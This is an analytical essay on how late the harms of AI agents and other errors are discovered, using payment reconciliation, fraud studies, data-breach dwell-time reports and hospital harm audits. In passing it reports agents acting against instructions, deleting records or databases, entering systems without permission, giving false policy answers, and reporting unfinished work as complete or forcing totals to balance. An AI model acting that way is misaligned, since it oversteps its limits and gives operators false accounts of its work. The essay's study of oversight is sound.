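*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) analyzed 480 AI incidents. The operators' own monitoring detected 24 (5%), and users, journalists, researchers, regulators and court cases revealed the other 456. As with software flaws, companies can keep quiet about incidents they find themselves, so internal monitoring probably detects well over 5% of all incidents.

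Operators' records and users' reports can also cover quite different events. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) compared the failures that Amazon's cloud service and the code-hosting site GitHub had announced with those that users had reported to an independent website. The two lists overlapped little. Even among Amazon's four major announced failures, only two matched users' reports. Adding up complaints therefore won't reproduce the operator's list, and neither list is complete.

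### People who don't complain

Some people never learn that they were harmed, or that an agent made the decision. Suppose an AI recruitment agent discards every application with a foreign phone number. The applicants receive the usual rejection, so they have no reason to complain, and the employer sees only that it has fewer applications to read. Anyone who believed Sam, Cursor's support agent, and bought a second subscription might also never have found out.

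People who gain from an error, like the packaging supplier in the duplicate-payment example, usually don't want to report it. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a customer who got an 80% discount from a small British firm's chatbot and placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The firm cancelled the order, and the case became known through a social media post. If the discount had been 8%, the firm might not have noticed it, and the customer would have had no reason to post about it.

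Other customers know about the harm but lack the time or evidence to pursue it. In November 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that passengers could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline had no such policy and refused the claim. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), it argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in February 2024 and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including fees and interest. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chat and persisted for some 15 months. A passenger without a screenshot, or with less spare time, would have had good reason to give up.

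Getting a complaint heard cost far more in the Horizon case. The Post Office settled the group's claim in 2019 for £57.75 million, but most of it went to legal costs and the company that had funded the case, leaving the claimants with roughly £20,000 each. Few of them could have sued alone. Some people also run out of time because a deadline for disputing a payment passes or because they die. According to a passage quoted in The Post Office Project's *Inquiry Report 1* (2025), a significant share of the managers who have died since the inquiry began had not received full redress.

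An operator can reach some of these people by checking decisions instead of waiting for objections. If the airline's agent gets one refusal in ten wrong, an employee who carefully reviews 50 randomly chosen refusals has a 99.5% chance of including at least one error, whether or not the passenger has noticed it. The small airline could do this in an afternoon, while waiting for an objection would take nearly seven months on average.

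## Payments and fraud: what reconciliation finds

Reconciliation can expose an agent's overpayment even if the supplier that gained from it never complains.

### Matching an agent's payments to the bank

In the invented example, the company's agent paid a packaging invoice twice. The company's ledger lists the payments the agent recorded in March, and the bank keeps its own list of what left the account. The accountant gets the statement directly from the bank, matches ledger entries to debits by amount, payee and reference, and lists any entries or debits left unmatched.

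| Payment | Ledger | Bank | Difference | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | €2,600 | €2,600 | €0 | None needed |
| Packaging | €8,400 | €16,800 | €8,400 | Two debits for one invoice |
| Courier | €312 | €321 | €9 | The agent swapped two digits in the ledger |
| Electricity | €1,150 | €0 | −€1,150 | Ordered on 31 March, debited on 1 April |
| Account fee | €0 | €25 | €25 | Nobody entered the bank's charge |
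| Total | €12,462 | €19,746 | €7,284 | |

The total difference of €7,284 matches no single payment because the late electricity debit offsets part of the loss. Totals can even agree by accident. If the agent had also recorded a different €8,400 payment that it never made, the two errors would have cancelled out, and only line-by-line matching would have revealed them.

The accountant then has to explain each difference with evidence from outside the two lists. The courier's invoice shows which amount was right, and the electricity payment is harmless if it appears on the April statement. Software can list the differences in seconds, but harms are discovered when someone explains them. A clerk in a hurry may label the second €8,400 a timing difference and not investigate further.

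GMA CPA, an accounting firm, describes closing the books as making sure that a company's records match its bank statements, what customers owe it and what it owes suppliers. Small errors can compound if nobody corrects them, but the accountant also gets another chance to find an error each month it stays in the books. For example, until someone corrects the packaging payment, each month's ledger will show €8,400 more in the bank than there is.

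### Citigroup's $81 trillion

A company doesn't have to wait until month-end to compare its records. In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025) traces the error to four small payments for an account in Brazil, which the bank's sanctions screening had stopped in mid-March. The bank soon cleared the payments, but they stayed stuck in its system. Technical staff told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen, where the amount field already contained 15 zeros. The employee didn't delete the zeros.

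A second official checked the transaction and missed the error too. About 90 minutes after the bank posted the credit, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. Staff reversed the entry several hours later, and no money left the bank.

The second official probably added little protection because they checked the same entry the first employee had just made. The third employee looked at different evidence. Lake (2025), in *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*, quotes the bank's statement that its controls found the error "between two Citi ledger accounts".

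The case makes reconciliation look more effective than it usually is. The sum was more than one and a half times the value of all the companies in the S&P 500 index, so the balances must have looked absurd. If the employee had typed $820 instead of $280, the balances would have looked almost normal. Citigroup also says that a payment of $81 trillion could not have gone through and that other controls would have kept the money in the bank. A human made the mistake. Estrada (2025), in *Citi’s $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*, notes that Citigroup did not confirm the amount.

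Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024, down from 13 the year before. A near miss is a payment of the wrong amount that the bank recovers. Banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so there are no comprehensive public figures. Citigroup told its regulators about one of the 2024 near misses, but the public learned of it only ten months later, when the *Financial Times* obtained an internal account.

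Similar silence may explain why there seems to be no well-documented public case of reconciliation uncovering an AI agent's payment error. Payment errors that become public tend to be conspicuous. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) describes Lobstar Wilde, a trading bot created by Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee. The bot misread a social media user's request for a small donation and sent the user its entire holding of one cryptocurrency, valued at up to $441,000. The recipient could see the error immediately, and reconciliation could not have recovered the money because blockchain transfers are irreversible.

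### When the records agree and the payment is wrong

If an agent pays for the wrong thing and records the payment correctly, the ledger and the bank statement agree. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, describes someone who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer has an ordinary order from the customer's account, and the card charge will match it. Only the agent provider's record of the instruction shows that the customer told the agent not to buy the shirt.

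Companies lose a lot of money on payments of this kind. *Apexanalytix report says overpayments start beyond AP* (Bacudo, 2026) summarises a study of $3.25 trillion in corporate spending. Duplicates made up 18% of the losses, payments tied to cancelled invoices, contracts or services 14%, and wrong prices 13%. If an agent keeps paying for a cleaning contract after the office manager has cancelled it, the accountant will find a matching debit for every ledger entry and would need a third record, such as the cancellation letter, to see the problem.

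Some duplicate payments also pass bank reconciliation. In the packaging example, the ledger showed one payment and the bank showed two. If the supplier had sent its invoice by email and again by post, and the agent had entered and paid both copies, the two ledger entries would have matched the two bank debits. The supplier's statement would still have shown the credit of €8,400.

Checks for duplicate invoices and payments don't catch them all. *Trustmi says USD $5 billion in payment errors detected* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that Trustmi, a company that screens businesses' payments, found errors in $1 of every $48 it examined. Duplicates accounted for about half of the affected value, although large companies typically already check for them. Trustmi caught these errors before any money left, so they never became late harms. It also profits from making such errors look common, and its figures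 measure the value of payments rather than their number, so a few large invoices can dominate them.

An agent can also delete a genuine invoice because it mistakes it for a duplicate. Accounting Today's *Rogue agents* describes an experiment in which Aaron Harris, chief technology officer of the accounting software company Sage, had an agent keep a fictional company's books on a spreadsheet. When two invoices arrived from one supplier for the same amount on the same day, the agent treated them as duplicates and deleted one without asking. If a real company's agent deleted a genuine invoice, reconciliation would not catch it, because neither the ledger nor the bank would show a payment. The company would probably find out when the supplier asked for its money.

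Small errors can go undetected even when the records disagree. Accountants often ignore differences below a set amount, called a tolerance, because investigating every one would cost more than it saves. Suppose the tolerance is €5, and an agent uses a slightly wrong exchange rate, so that the bank takes €3.10 more than the ledger shows on each of 2,000 payments a month. The company loses €6,200 a month, but nobody investigates because each difference is below the tolerance.

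The company could catch this by adding up the differences it ignores. If each €3.10 error were equally likely to favour the company or go against it, most would cancel out. The monthly total would typically be about €139 (€3.10 × √2,000) in either direction, so a total of €6,200 could not be due to chance.

Reconciliation is weakest when the same agent has written both records. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to email, purchasing, accounting and payment systems can collapse decades of financial controls into one identity. A company might also let its payment agent copy the bank's transactions into the accounting software. If that agent mistook the second packaging debit for a duplicate line and left it out, much as Harris's agent deleted the invoice, the two lists would match.

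The accountant could still find the error by checking the closing balance on the bank's own website, which would be €8,400 lower than the balance in the company's books. A single independent figure can show that something is missing, but not what it is. A difference also doesn't show which record is wrong. Subpostmasters, for example, paid for shortfalls that existed only in Horizon's records.

### How long a repeated check takes

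Suppose an accountant reconciles the books every *T* days. Each check catches a given error with probability *s*, and she takes *c* days to work through the results. An error is equally likely to happen on any day between two checks, so the next check comes *T*/2 days later on average.

The first check finds a share *s* of the errors, and the rest stay in the books for later checks. If each check has the same chance of finding a given error, that takes 1/*s* checks on average, or 1.25 checks when *s* is 0.8. The wait for the first check is already counted, which leaves 1/*s* − 1 further intervals of *T* days. Adding the processing time gives the mean latency:

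*T*/2 + *T*(1/*s* − 1) + *c* = *T*(1/*s* − 1/2) + *c*

For a monthly check with *T* = 30, *s* = 0.8 and *c* = 5, this is 30 × (1.25 − 0.5) + 5 = 27.5 days.

| Days between checks | Sensitivity | Processing days | Mean latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 5.75 days |
| 7 | 0.8 | 5 | 10.25 days |
| 30 | 0.8 | 5 | 27.5 days |
| 30 | 0.4 | 5 | 65 days |
| 90 | 0.8 | 5 | 72.5 days |

Halving the sensitivity of a monthly check delays discovery almost as much as switching to quarterly reconciliation. Going from weekly to daily checks shortens the delay by less than five days, and nearly all of the remaining delay is processing time. A company that already reconciles every day should therefore focus on explaining differences faster.

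Some errors also take much longer than average to discover. With the monthly check, the company discovers 80% of errors after a mean of 20 days, 16% after a mean of 50 days, and the other 4% after a mean of 80 days or more.

The formula assumes that an error missed this month has the same chance of being found next month. That is reasonable if the accountant missed it because she was tired, but wrong if the check is set to ignore such errors, such as differences of up to €5, because it will miss them every month.

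Suppose a monthly check finds 80% of errors in the first month, as in the example above, but can never find the other 20%. This check would find fewer errors overall but appear faster. The company's records would show a mean latency of 20 days instead of 27.5, because the errors it missed would never enter the average.

A one-time audit of a sample misses far more errors. If an auditor examines 5% of a quarter's payments and finds 90% of the errors among them, the audit finds 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5% of all the errors, or nine out of 200. Because the audit isn't repeated, the other 191 stay hidden unless another channel reveals them.

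Auditing 5% of each new quarter's payments would not catch errors in older payments. If the auditor drew from all past payments, giving each a 5% chance of selection every quarter, each audit would have an overall sensitivity of 0.045 for any given error. The formula then gives a mean latency of about 1,955 days, or more than five years, before any processing time.

A sample audit is much better for estimating the number of errors. An auditor who finds nine errors and knows the audit's sensitivity can estimate that the quarter contained about 200. If several of the nine are payments on cancelled contracts, the company can search all its payments for that mistake, much as Anthropic searched its transcripts once it knew what to look for.

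### Who finds fraud, and how long it lasts

The largest body of evidence on how companies discover wrong payments concerns theft by their own staff. For its 2026 study, ACFE asked certified fraud examiners about cases they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Of the 2,402 cases, 43% were discovered through tips and about 5% through account reconciliation.

| How the fraud came to light | Share of cases | Median duration |
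|---|---|---|
| Surveillance or monitoring | 2% | 6 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 months |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Document examination | 5% | 12 months |
| Accident | 4% | 12 months |
| Confession | 1% | 14 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |
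| Notification by police | 2% | 24 months |

Other methods account for the remaining 5%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, while 14% were anonymous. People who didn't use a formal reporting channel most often told their direct supervisor, so managers need to know how to handle tips. Frauds lasted a median of 11 months at organisations with formal reporting channels and 17 months at those without.

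The low share for reconciliation doesn't mean it is a weak check, because each examiner described only the largest fraud they had investigated in the period. A €200 theft that a bookkeeper noticed in the first month and the thief repaid would hardly have been anyone's largest case, and a fraud examiner might never have heard of it. The study also doesn't count how many reconciliations companies carried out, so it can't show how often one succeeds.

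Median durations tend to support frequent checks. Frauds that lasted six months or less had a median loss of $40,000, compared with $1.115 million for those that lasted more than five years. However, the study can't show that a company could cut a two-year fraud to eight months by reconciling its accounts.

Frauds found by reconciliation may be shorter partly because different methods find different kinds of fraud. Thefts of cash on hand lasted a median of 9 months, while financial statement fraud lasted 24. A cash count can reveal missing banknotes within weeks but can't reveal that an executive has invented revenue. If reconciliation mostly finds simple thefts, the frauds it finds will be short even if it doesn't speed up detection.

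Companies that monitor their payments closely are also likely to train their staff, check their suppliers and answer their hotlines. Any of these could shorten a fraud, but the study attributes a fraud's length only to the method that first revealed it. It also includes only frauds that somebody found, fully investigated and traced to a likely culprit, so the frauds a method missed don't lengthen that method's median duration.

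The loss figures are less certain than they look. The highest median loss for any detection method is $890,000 in the study's chart of losses and durations but $500,000 in its statistical table. The table covers only 1,044 cases, and tips make up 33% of them, compared with 43% in the full set, so it isn't a representative sample. In the table, frauds found by reconciliation have a median loss of $163,000, higher than the $138,000 for tips, although those frauds were shorter. Some groups in the table are also small, with 34 cases for surveillance and 16 for confessions.

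An experiment could show whether more frequent reconciliation leads to errors being found sooner. A company with many branches could randomly assign half of them to weekly reconciliation and keep the others on a monthly schedule. If it planted the same harmless errors in both groups, any clear difference in how long the errors went undetected would come from the schedule.

### Why an agent's error is different from a theft

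Most fraudsters try to hide what they did. In ACFE's study, only 11% of frauds involved no concealment. The culprit created false paper documents in 39% of cases, entered false transactions in the accounting system in 19%, and forced or altered the reconciliation itself in 7%.

This could explain why frauds found by reconciliation had lasted eight months, even though a monthly check with a sensitivity of 80% finds errors in less than one month on average. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that every victim reconciled monthly, with the same chance of detection each time. For half the frauds to last eight months, that chance would have to be only about 8%, since 0.92⁸ is about 0.5. Reconciliation's own sensitivity would have been even lower, because other methods could have caught the same frauds first. Some victims presumably didn't reconcile the relevant account at all.

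An agent that sends a payment twice after a timeout has no reason to forge the bank statement, so reconciliation should find its errors faster than it finds fraud, though how much faster is unknown. But agents sometimes report unfinished work as complete, and an agent that prepares the reconciliation might enter a balancing figure to make the totals agree. The accountant would then have to deal with an altered reconciliation even though nobody meant to steal anything.

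Tips, the most common channel, may also work less well for agents. In 84% of the frauds, the culprit had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, such as refusing to take holidays or being unusually close to a supplier. Colleagues can notice and report these signs without seeing the accounts. An agent that pays the wrong supplier doesn't show such signs, so a colleague would have to notice the payment itself. Employees who work with the agent can still report an odd invoice, but if the agent has replaced the clerk who used to read the invoices, there may be no one who sees them.

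Fraud usually consists of many thefts, so a company has many chances to catch one. It has similar chances to catch an agent that repeats an error, such as using the wrong exchange rate. But a single mistaken payment leaves only one set of traces, and the harm doesn't grow large enough to attract attention.

### Deadlines for getting the money back

A consumer who discovers an error too late may lose the easiest way to recover the money. In the US, Regulation E gives consumers a formal procedure for disputing errors in electronic payments. Benton (2025), in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*, explains that the bank must receive the complaint within 60 days of sending the first statement that shows the error. The bank then normally has ten business days to investigate, or 45 calendar days if it provisionally returns the money. If it finds an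 error, it has one business day to correct it.

Suppose a household's agent orders one rent payment on 3 April, and the bank makes it twice. The bank sends the April statement on 30 April, so the complaint must arrive by 29 June, 60 days later. If the household checks its accounts only at the end of each quarter, it will find the duplicate payment on 30 June, a day too late.

If checks have a sensitivity of 80% and processing takes five days, quarterly checks would find only about 53% of errors in time. They would come too late for every error from the first month of the quarter and would miss a fifth of the rest. Monthly checks would find 96% in time, because each error would be checked twice before its deadline. Under the formula's assumptions, both schedules would eventually find every error, but a household checking quarterly would find nearly half of them after the deadline.

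A bank that receives a late complaint doesn't have to follow the formal procedure, but the CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance, says that the legal limits on a customer's losses still apply if the payment was unauthorised. Federal Reserve examiners have found that some banks misunderstand how these limits apply to late claims, according to *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* in Consumer Compliance Outlook. The consultancy Wipfli warns in *Regulation E error resolution misconceptions and common errors* that a bank's written procedures may require staff to deny claims received after 60 days.

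The exception also has a limit when errors repeat. A customer who doesn't report unauthorised payments in time can be liable for further ones after the 60 days, if the bank can show that an earlier report would have prevented them. A customer who discovers the errors late can therefore lose the money from the newest payments, even if the bank has to refund older ones.

The exception may not help when an agent makes a mistake. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reports that banks treat an agent's purchase as authorised by the customer, even if the agent bought the wrong item. It names American Express as the only credit card provider that offers protection against such purchases. A customer therefore has a better claim if the bank carried out one order twice than if the agent sent two orders, although the loss is the same.

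Regulation E covers only consumers' accounts, so a business usually has to ask the recipient for its money. In ACFE's study, 56% of the organisations recovered nothing from the fraud and only 15% recovered everything. It should be easier to recover money from an honest supplier than from a thief who has spent it, but recipients of a mistaken payment don't always return it willingly. In 2020 Citigroup accidentally wired $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon instead of a $7.8 million interest payment. As Lake recounts, a two-year legal battle followed.

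## Data breaches: who notices first, and after how long

Many companies learn from somebody else that their customer database has been stolen. The thief takes a copy and the company still has the original, so reconciliation can't reveal the theft the way it can reveal an agent's duplicate payment, which leaves the bank account short.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) shows how often that happens. It draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 and groups intrusions by who first noticed or revealed them: the victim, an outside organisation such as a police force or security company, or the attacker, who typically leaves a ransom note. Mandiant measures the delay as dwell time, the time from break-in to detection. Google Cloud, Mandiant's parent, gives the corresponding median dwell times for 2024 in its summary of the previous edition.

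| Who noticed first | Share, 2024 | Share, 2025 | Median days, 2024 | Median days, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim | 43% | 52% | 10 | 9 |
| An outside organisation | 43% | 34% | 26 | 25 or 26 |
| The attacker | 14% | 14% | 5 | 7 |
| All cases | 100% | 100% | 11 | 14 |

Mandiant gives the 2025 median for notification by outside organisations as 25 days in its text and 26 in its chart. The text also calls the 25 days a significant increase from 11 days in 2024, but this seems to compare two different groups. In 2024, the median was 26 days for notification by outside organisations and 5 for notification by attackers, so the figure of 11 must combine them.

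The 2025 median of 25 days almost certainly excludes attackers' own announcements. Half of those came within 7 days, so for a combined median to be 25, hardly any of the rest could have come between day 8 and day 24. Outside organisations probably took about as long to notify victims in 2025 as in 2024.

### More self-detection, longer delays

Victims found more of the intrusions themselves in 2025, and they usually find them sooner than outsiders do. Yet the overall median time to discovery rose by three days. An example with nine invented cases a year shows how this can happen.

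| | Victim noticed | Outsider noticed | Attacker announced | Median of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1, 9, 12 days | 6, 10, 26, 40, 50 days | 7 days | 10 days |
| Second year | 1, 3, 9, 60, 122 days | 20, 26, 40 days | 7 days | 20 days |

The number of cases that victims noticed first rises from three in the first year to five in the second, while the median for each channel stays the same. But only four cases in the second year lasted 12 days or less, down from six. The victims' median is still 9 days because it depends only on their middle case, however long their slowest one lasted.

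Mandiant's real cases changed in a similar way. The share of intrusions that lasted a week or less fell from 45.1% to 41.5%, while the share that lasted between a week and six months rose from 41.5% to 46.8%. The share that lasted more than six months fell from 13.4% to 11.6%. If cases are spread evenly between day 8 and day 30, these changes are enough to raise the median by about three days.

Mandiant attributes the rise largely to espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who use false or stolen identities to get hired and earn money for the regime. Both kinds of case had a median dwell time of 122 days. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups Mandiant encountered, up from 8% in 2024. Mandiant's explanation fits the data, because the share of cases lasting one to six months grew by 2.8 percentage points, more than any other duration range.

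These cases take a long time to discover, largely regardless of who eventually notices. A spy avoids disrupting the victim's work. The IT worker has a company-issued login and may do the job well enough to keep it. Several of these IT workers had been working for their victims for more than a year before anyone found out.

Over a longer period, too, the share of intrusions that victims discover on their own is a poor guide to how long discovery takes. Between 2017 and 2022 that share fell from 62% to 37%, but the median dwell time also fell, from 101 days to 16.

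### Attackers who announce themselves

Ransomware makes a victim's files unreadable until the victim pays for the key. The attacker has to contact the victim to collect the money, which reveals the attack. In 44% of the ransomware cases from 2025, the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attacker. Victims noticed 41% themselves, and outside organisations reported the other 15%.

Ransomware intrusions lasted a median of nine days. None lasted more than a year, compared with 7% of other intrusions.

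In ransomware intrusions, attackers announced themselves after a median of five days, while victims who noticed the intrusion on their own took a median of 12 days. If an attacker encrypts the files on the third day, a victim who would have found the intrusion on the fourth is counted as having learned of it from the attacker. The victims' own discoveries therefore come disproportionately from attackers who worked slowly, so the longer median doesn't mean that victims were bad at detection.

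A data set with more ransomware will tend to show shorter delays, even if nobody has become better at noticing breaches. Ransomware made up 13% of Mandiant's cases, and 48.1% of the ransomware cases were discovered within a week, compared with 40.5% of the others. This raised the overall share discovered within a week by only one percentage point. If ransomware had made up half of all cases, that share would have been about 44%, which would have reversed most of its fall from 2024.

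Extortionists can also wait before telling their victims about a breach. In September 2025, a group claiming a link to the CL0P extortion brand emailed organisations to say that it had stolen documents from their Oracle business software. Mandiant found that the attackers had been trying to break in since July and had succeeded by August. The attackers decided when these victims would find out, and a thief who wanted the documents for espionage would have had no reason to tell them.

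### When discovery comes after the logs are gone

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a hidden program that lets an intruder return at will. Attackers install it on network equipment that can't run ordinary security software. Kutscher (2026) explains in *M-Trends 2026* that investigators may find few traces of it because these devices have little storage and the program runs in memory.

A company that keeps the usual 90 days of logs and discovers a BRICKSTORM intrusion after the average 393 days can examine only the last 23% of the intrusion. It lost its records of the break-in about ten months before discovering the intrusion.

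The company may then be unable to tell customers what the intruder took. Mandiant warns that without proof of the extent of a theft, breached companies may have to assume the worst case and disclose it. A company could therefore send the same letter to customers whose files the intruder never opened and to customers whose files are for sale.

Mandiant's figures for all 2025 cases show how often an intrusion outlasts the logs.

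| How long the company keeps logs | Intrusions that lasted longer |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 58.4% |
| 30 days | 38.3% |
| 6 months | 11.6% |
| 1 year | 6.0% |
| 5 years | 0.2% |

A company that keeps logs for 90 days would lose the beginning of between 11.6% and 38.3% of intrusions. For espionage and North Korean IT workers, the share is more than half, since half of those cases lasted at least 122 days. If the company kept logs for only 14 days, the overall median length of an intrusion, it would lose the beginning of half of all intrusions.

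Missing logs can also make the measured delay too short. Mandiant counts from the first evidence of malicious activity, so the count starts too late if the earliest evidence is gone. If a company's only evidence is logs that it keeps for 90 days, the measured dwell time can never exceed 90 days. Investigators can sometimes date a break-in from other traces, such as when a file appeared, but some intruders falsify those times. Mandiant saw intruders removing traces of their activity in about a quarter of its 2025 investigations.

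Keeping logs longer doesn't help if the intruder can delete them. Mandiant advises companies to copy logs immediately to a central store and to raise an alarm if a machine unexpectedly stops sending them. Companies also need to suspend automatic deletion as soon as they discover a breach, because otherwise they lose a day of evidence for every day they investigate.

### Why IBM counts in months

For its latest annual study, IBM (2026) analysed breaches at 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026. The organisations took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The 183 days are about 13 times Mandiant's median.

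| | Mandiant | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025 | Data breaches at 602 organisations |
| Evidence | Forensic investigations | Interviews |
| Cause | Attackers, including malicious insiders | Malicious attacks 55%, human error 23%, IT failures 22% |
| End of the delay | Someone detects the intruder | The organisation identifies the breach |
| Average delay | Median of 14 days | Mean of 183 days |

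Part of the gap comes from comparing a median with a mean. A few very long intrusions can raise the mean a lot while barely changing the median. Mandiant's bands allow a rough estimate of the mean for its own cases. If every case lasted the shortest time in its band, the mean would be about 45 days. If every case lasted the midpoint of its band, and those in the open-ended top band lasted five years, the mean would be about 116 days. More than half of those 116 days would come from the 6% of intrusions that lasted over a year.

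So Mandiant's mean could well be eight times its median, which would close much of the gap with IBM. The rest of the gap probably reflects differences in the two studies' cases and evidence. Every case in IBM's study is a data breach, but Mandiant found evidence of data theft in only 40% of its investigations. In some of the others, the victim may have stopped the intruder before anything was stolen. Dwell time in those cases measures how long the intruder had to cause harm, and there may have been no harm to discover late.

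IBM's dates also depend partly on what people remember. The Ponemon Institute, which conducts the research, interviewed more than 3,500 security and business leaders for the latest edition, according to FM magazine's *Data breach costs climb as AI-powered attacks surge*. Those leaders may know when their company announced a breach better than when it began. Mandiant can check dates against whatever records survive.

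The two studies agree much more closely on who notices. In IBM's 2025 edition, companies' own security teams found 50% of the breaches, up from 42% the year before and 33% in 2023. Who found the breach made less difference to the delay in IBM's data than in Mandiant's. In IBM's, these teams took an average of 172 days to identify a breach, only nine days less than the average for all breaches. In Mandiant's, the median delay was nearly three times as long when an outside organisation found the breach as when the victim did.

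Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) notes that the time to identify and contain a breach rose for the first time in five years, to 247 days, and suggests that complex attacks using AI caused the increase. If so, the attacks mainly slowed containment, which took four days longer than in the previous edition, while identification took two days longer.

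### Verizon and breaches at suppliers

Verizon, an American telecommunications company, publishes another large annual study. Its coding scheme, VERIS, records separately how a victim discovered a breach and how long that took. VERIS classes an attacker's own disclosure as external discovery, so Verizon's external share can't be compared directly with Mandiant's 34%. Mandiant's regional figures also count attackers' disclosures as external. In the Americas, outside organisations reported 33% of cases and attackers disclosed 17%, so Mandiant counts half of all cases there as external.

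The Verizon study also shows why a victim may have to wait for an outsider to notice a breach. Third parties such as suppliers were involved in 48% of the breaches in its 2026 edition, up from 30%, according to the blog jcmunera. In 2025, for instance, attackers stole access tokens from Salesloft Drift, a sales application, and used them to copy its customers' data from Salesforce. Because the tokens were genuine, a customer checking its own records could easily have mistaken the copying for normal use. The supplier could more easily see that many of its customers had the same problem.

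### Breaches that no study counts

These studies cover only intruders whom someone eventually noticed. As with old software flaws, finding an intruder who has been there for years raises the average delay, even though it makes the company safer. Mandiant's higher median for 2025 could therefore partly reflect better searches for long-hidden spies.

The published figures also leave out some breaches that were discovered. A company that removes an intruder within an hour may never need to hire Mandiant, so Mandiant's records probably omit many quick discoveries. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) included only breaches that exposed between 2,960 and 113,620 records, which excludes very small and very large ones. It's hard to say whether these omissions make the published delays too long or too short overall.

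### What carries over to agents

Most agents have no reason to hide from their operator, and many leave a complete transcript. That should make their errors easier to discover than an intruder's break-in, but IBM's figures suggest that it may not help very much. In the 2025 edition, companies took an average of 162 days to identify breaches caused by employee error and 167 days for those caused by system errors, only about a month less than the 194 days for breaches by malicious insiders.

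Mistakes and thefts may expose different kinds of data, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how much concealment delays discovery. But an employee who accidentally makes a folder public doesn't delete the evidence, and the company can remain unaware because nobody checks the folder's settings. An AI agent's error can go unnoticed for the same reason.

Like North Korean IT workers, AI agents get a valid login from the company and are expected to read files, send messages and change records. Alerts designed to detect outsiders on the network won't flag either group. The IT workers do conceal who they are, so their median of 122 days before discovery may be too long an estimate for agents, but 14 days could easily be too short.

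Monitoring what a login is used for would help, but few companies do this for AI systems. Baker Donelson reports that 46% of the organisations in IBM's study secure the machine accounts and keys in their AI workflows, and that 36% of those, or about one in six organisations overall, monitor how those accounts are used.

Some of the ways that intrusions come to light will rarely reveal an agent's mistakes. Attackers announced the intrusion themselves in 14% of Mandiant's cases, but nobody will announce that an agent sent a customer the wrong refund, because there is no ransom to collect. Police forces and security companies can recognise a criminal group by the servers and programs it has used against other victims, but a wrong refund won't match any known group. They are more likely to help when an agent breaks into someone else's system. Even then, the victim may notice first, as Hugging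 Face did when it found OpenAI's agents within five days.

Some agent errors are obvious without anyone looking for them, as the deletion of SaaStr's production database was. A collection of agent incidents with many such deletions would show short discovery delays, for the same reason that a collection of data breaches with many ransomware cases does.

The advantage of transcripts also depends on the operator knowing that the agent exists. In IBM's latest study, 43% of organisations reported incidents involving "shadow AI" (AI tools that employees use without approval), up from 20% a year earlier. If an employee runs an agent through a personal account, the employer can't control how long the transcript is kept and may not be able to read it.

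Operators that do control their transcripts face the same retention problem as BRICKSTORM's victims. If an agent's mistake takes 162 days to discover, the average for employee errors in IBM's 2025 edition, a transcript kept for 90 days will have been deleted 72 days before the discovery.

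## Hospital harm: what reporting systems miss

Studies of fraud and data breaches count only the cases that somebody discovered, so they can't show how many went undiscovered. Hospital research can partly fill this gap because hospitals keep a record of each patient's treatment whether or not anyone thinks something went wrong. Outside reviewers can read a sample of those records, list the harms they find and check how many the hospital had already recorded as harms.

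The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) did this for Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. The office published the result in July 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*.

### Finding the missing total

HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022) examined a random sample of 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. Nurses first searched each patient's record for triggers, clues that the patient may have come to harm, such as a note about a fall. Physicians then read the flagged records in full and decided whether harm had occurred. They also read the record of every patient who had returned to hospital within 30 days, even if the nurse had flagged nothing. The physicians found 299 harm events, and the report estimated that 25% of Medicare patients had suffered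 at least one during their hospital stay.

In 2023 the inspectors asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting or other surveillance systems had captured each event. The hospitals answered for 266 events, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025).

| Had the hospital captured the event? | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 94 | 35% |
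| No | About 130 | 49% |
| Unclear | About 42 | 16% |

The headline figure of one half therefore includes only the events that hospitals definitely missed. If they had also missed all the unclear ones, the share would be 65%.

HHS OIG's earlier study, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), found that hospitals had missed 86% of events. The fall from 86% to 49% overstates the improvement, because the earlier figures have no "unclear" category. The share that hospitals definitely captured rose from 14% to 35%.

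Hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The hospitals' own reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events, and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%.

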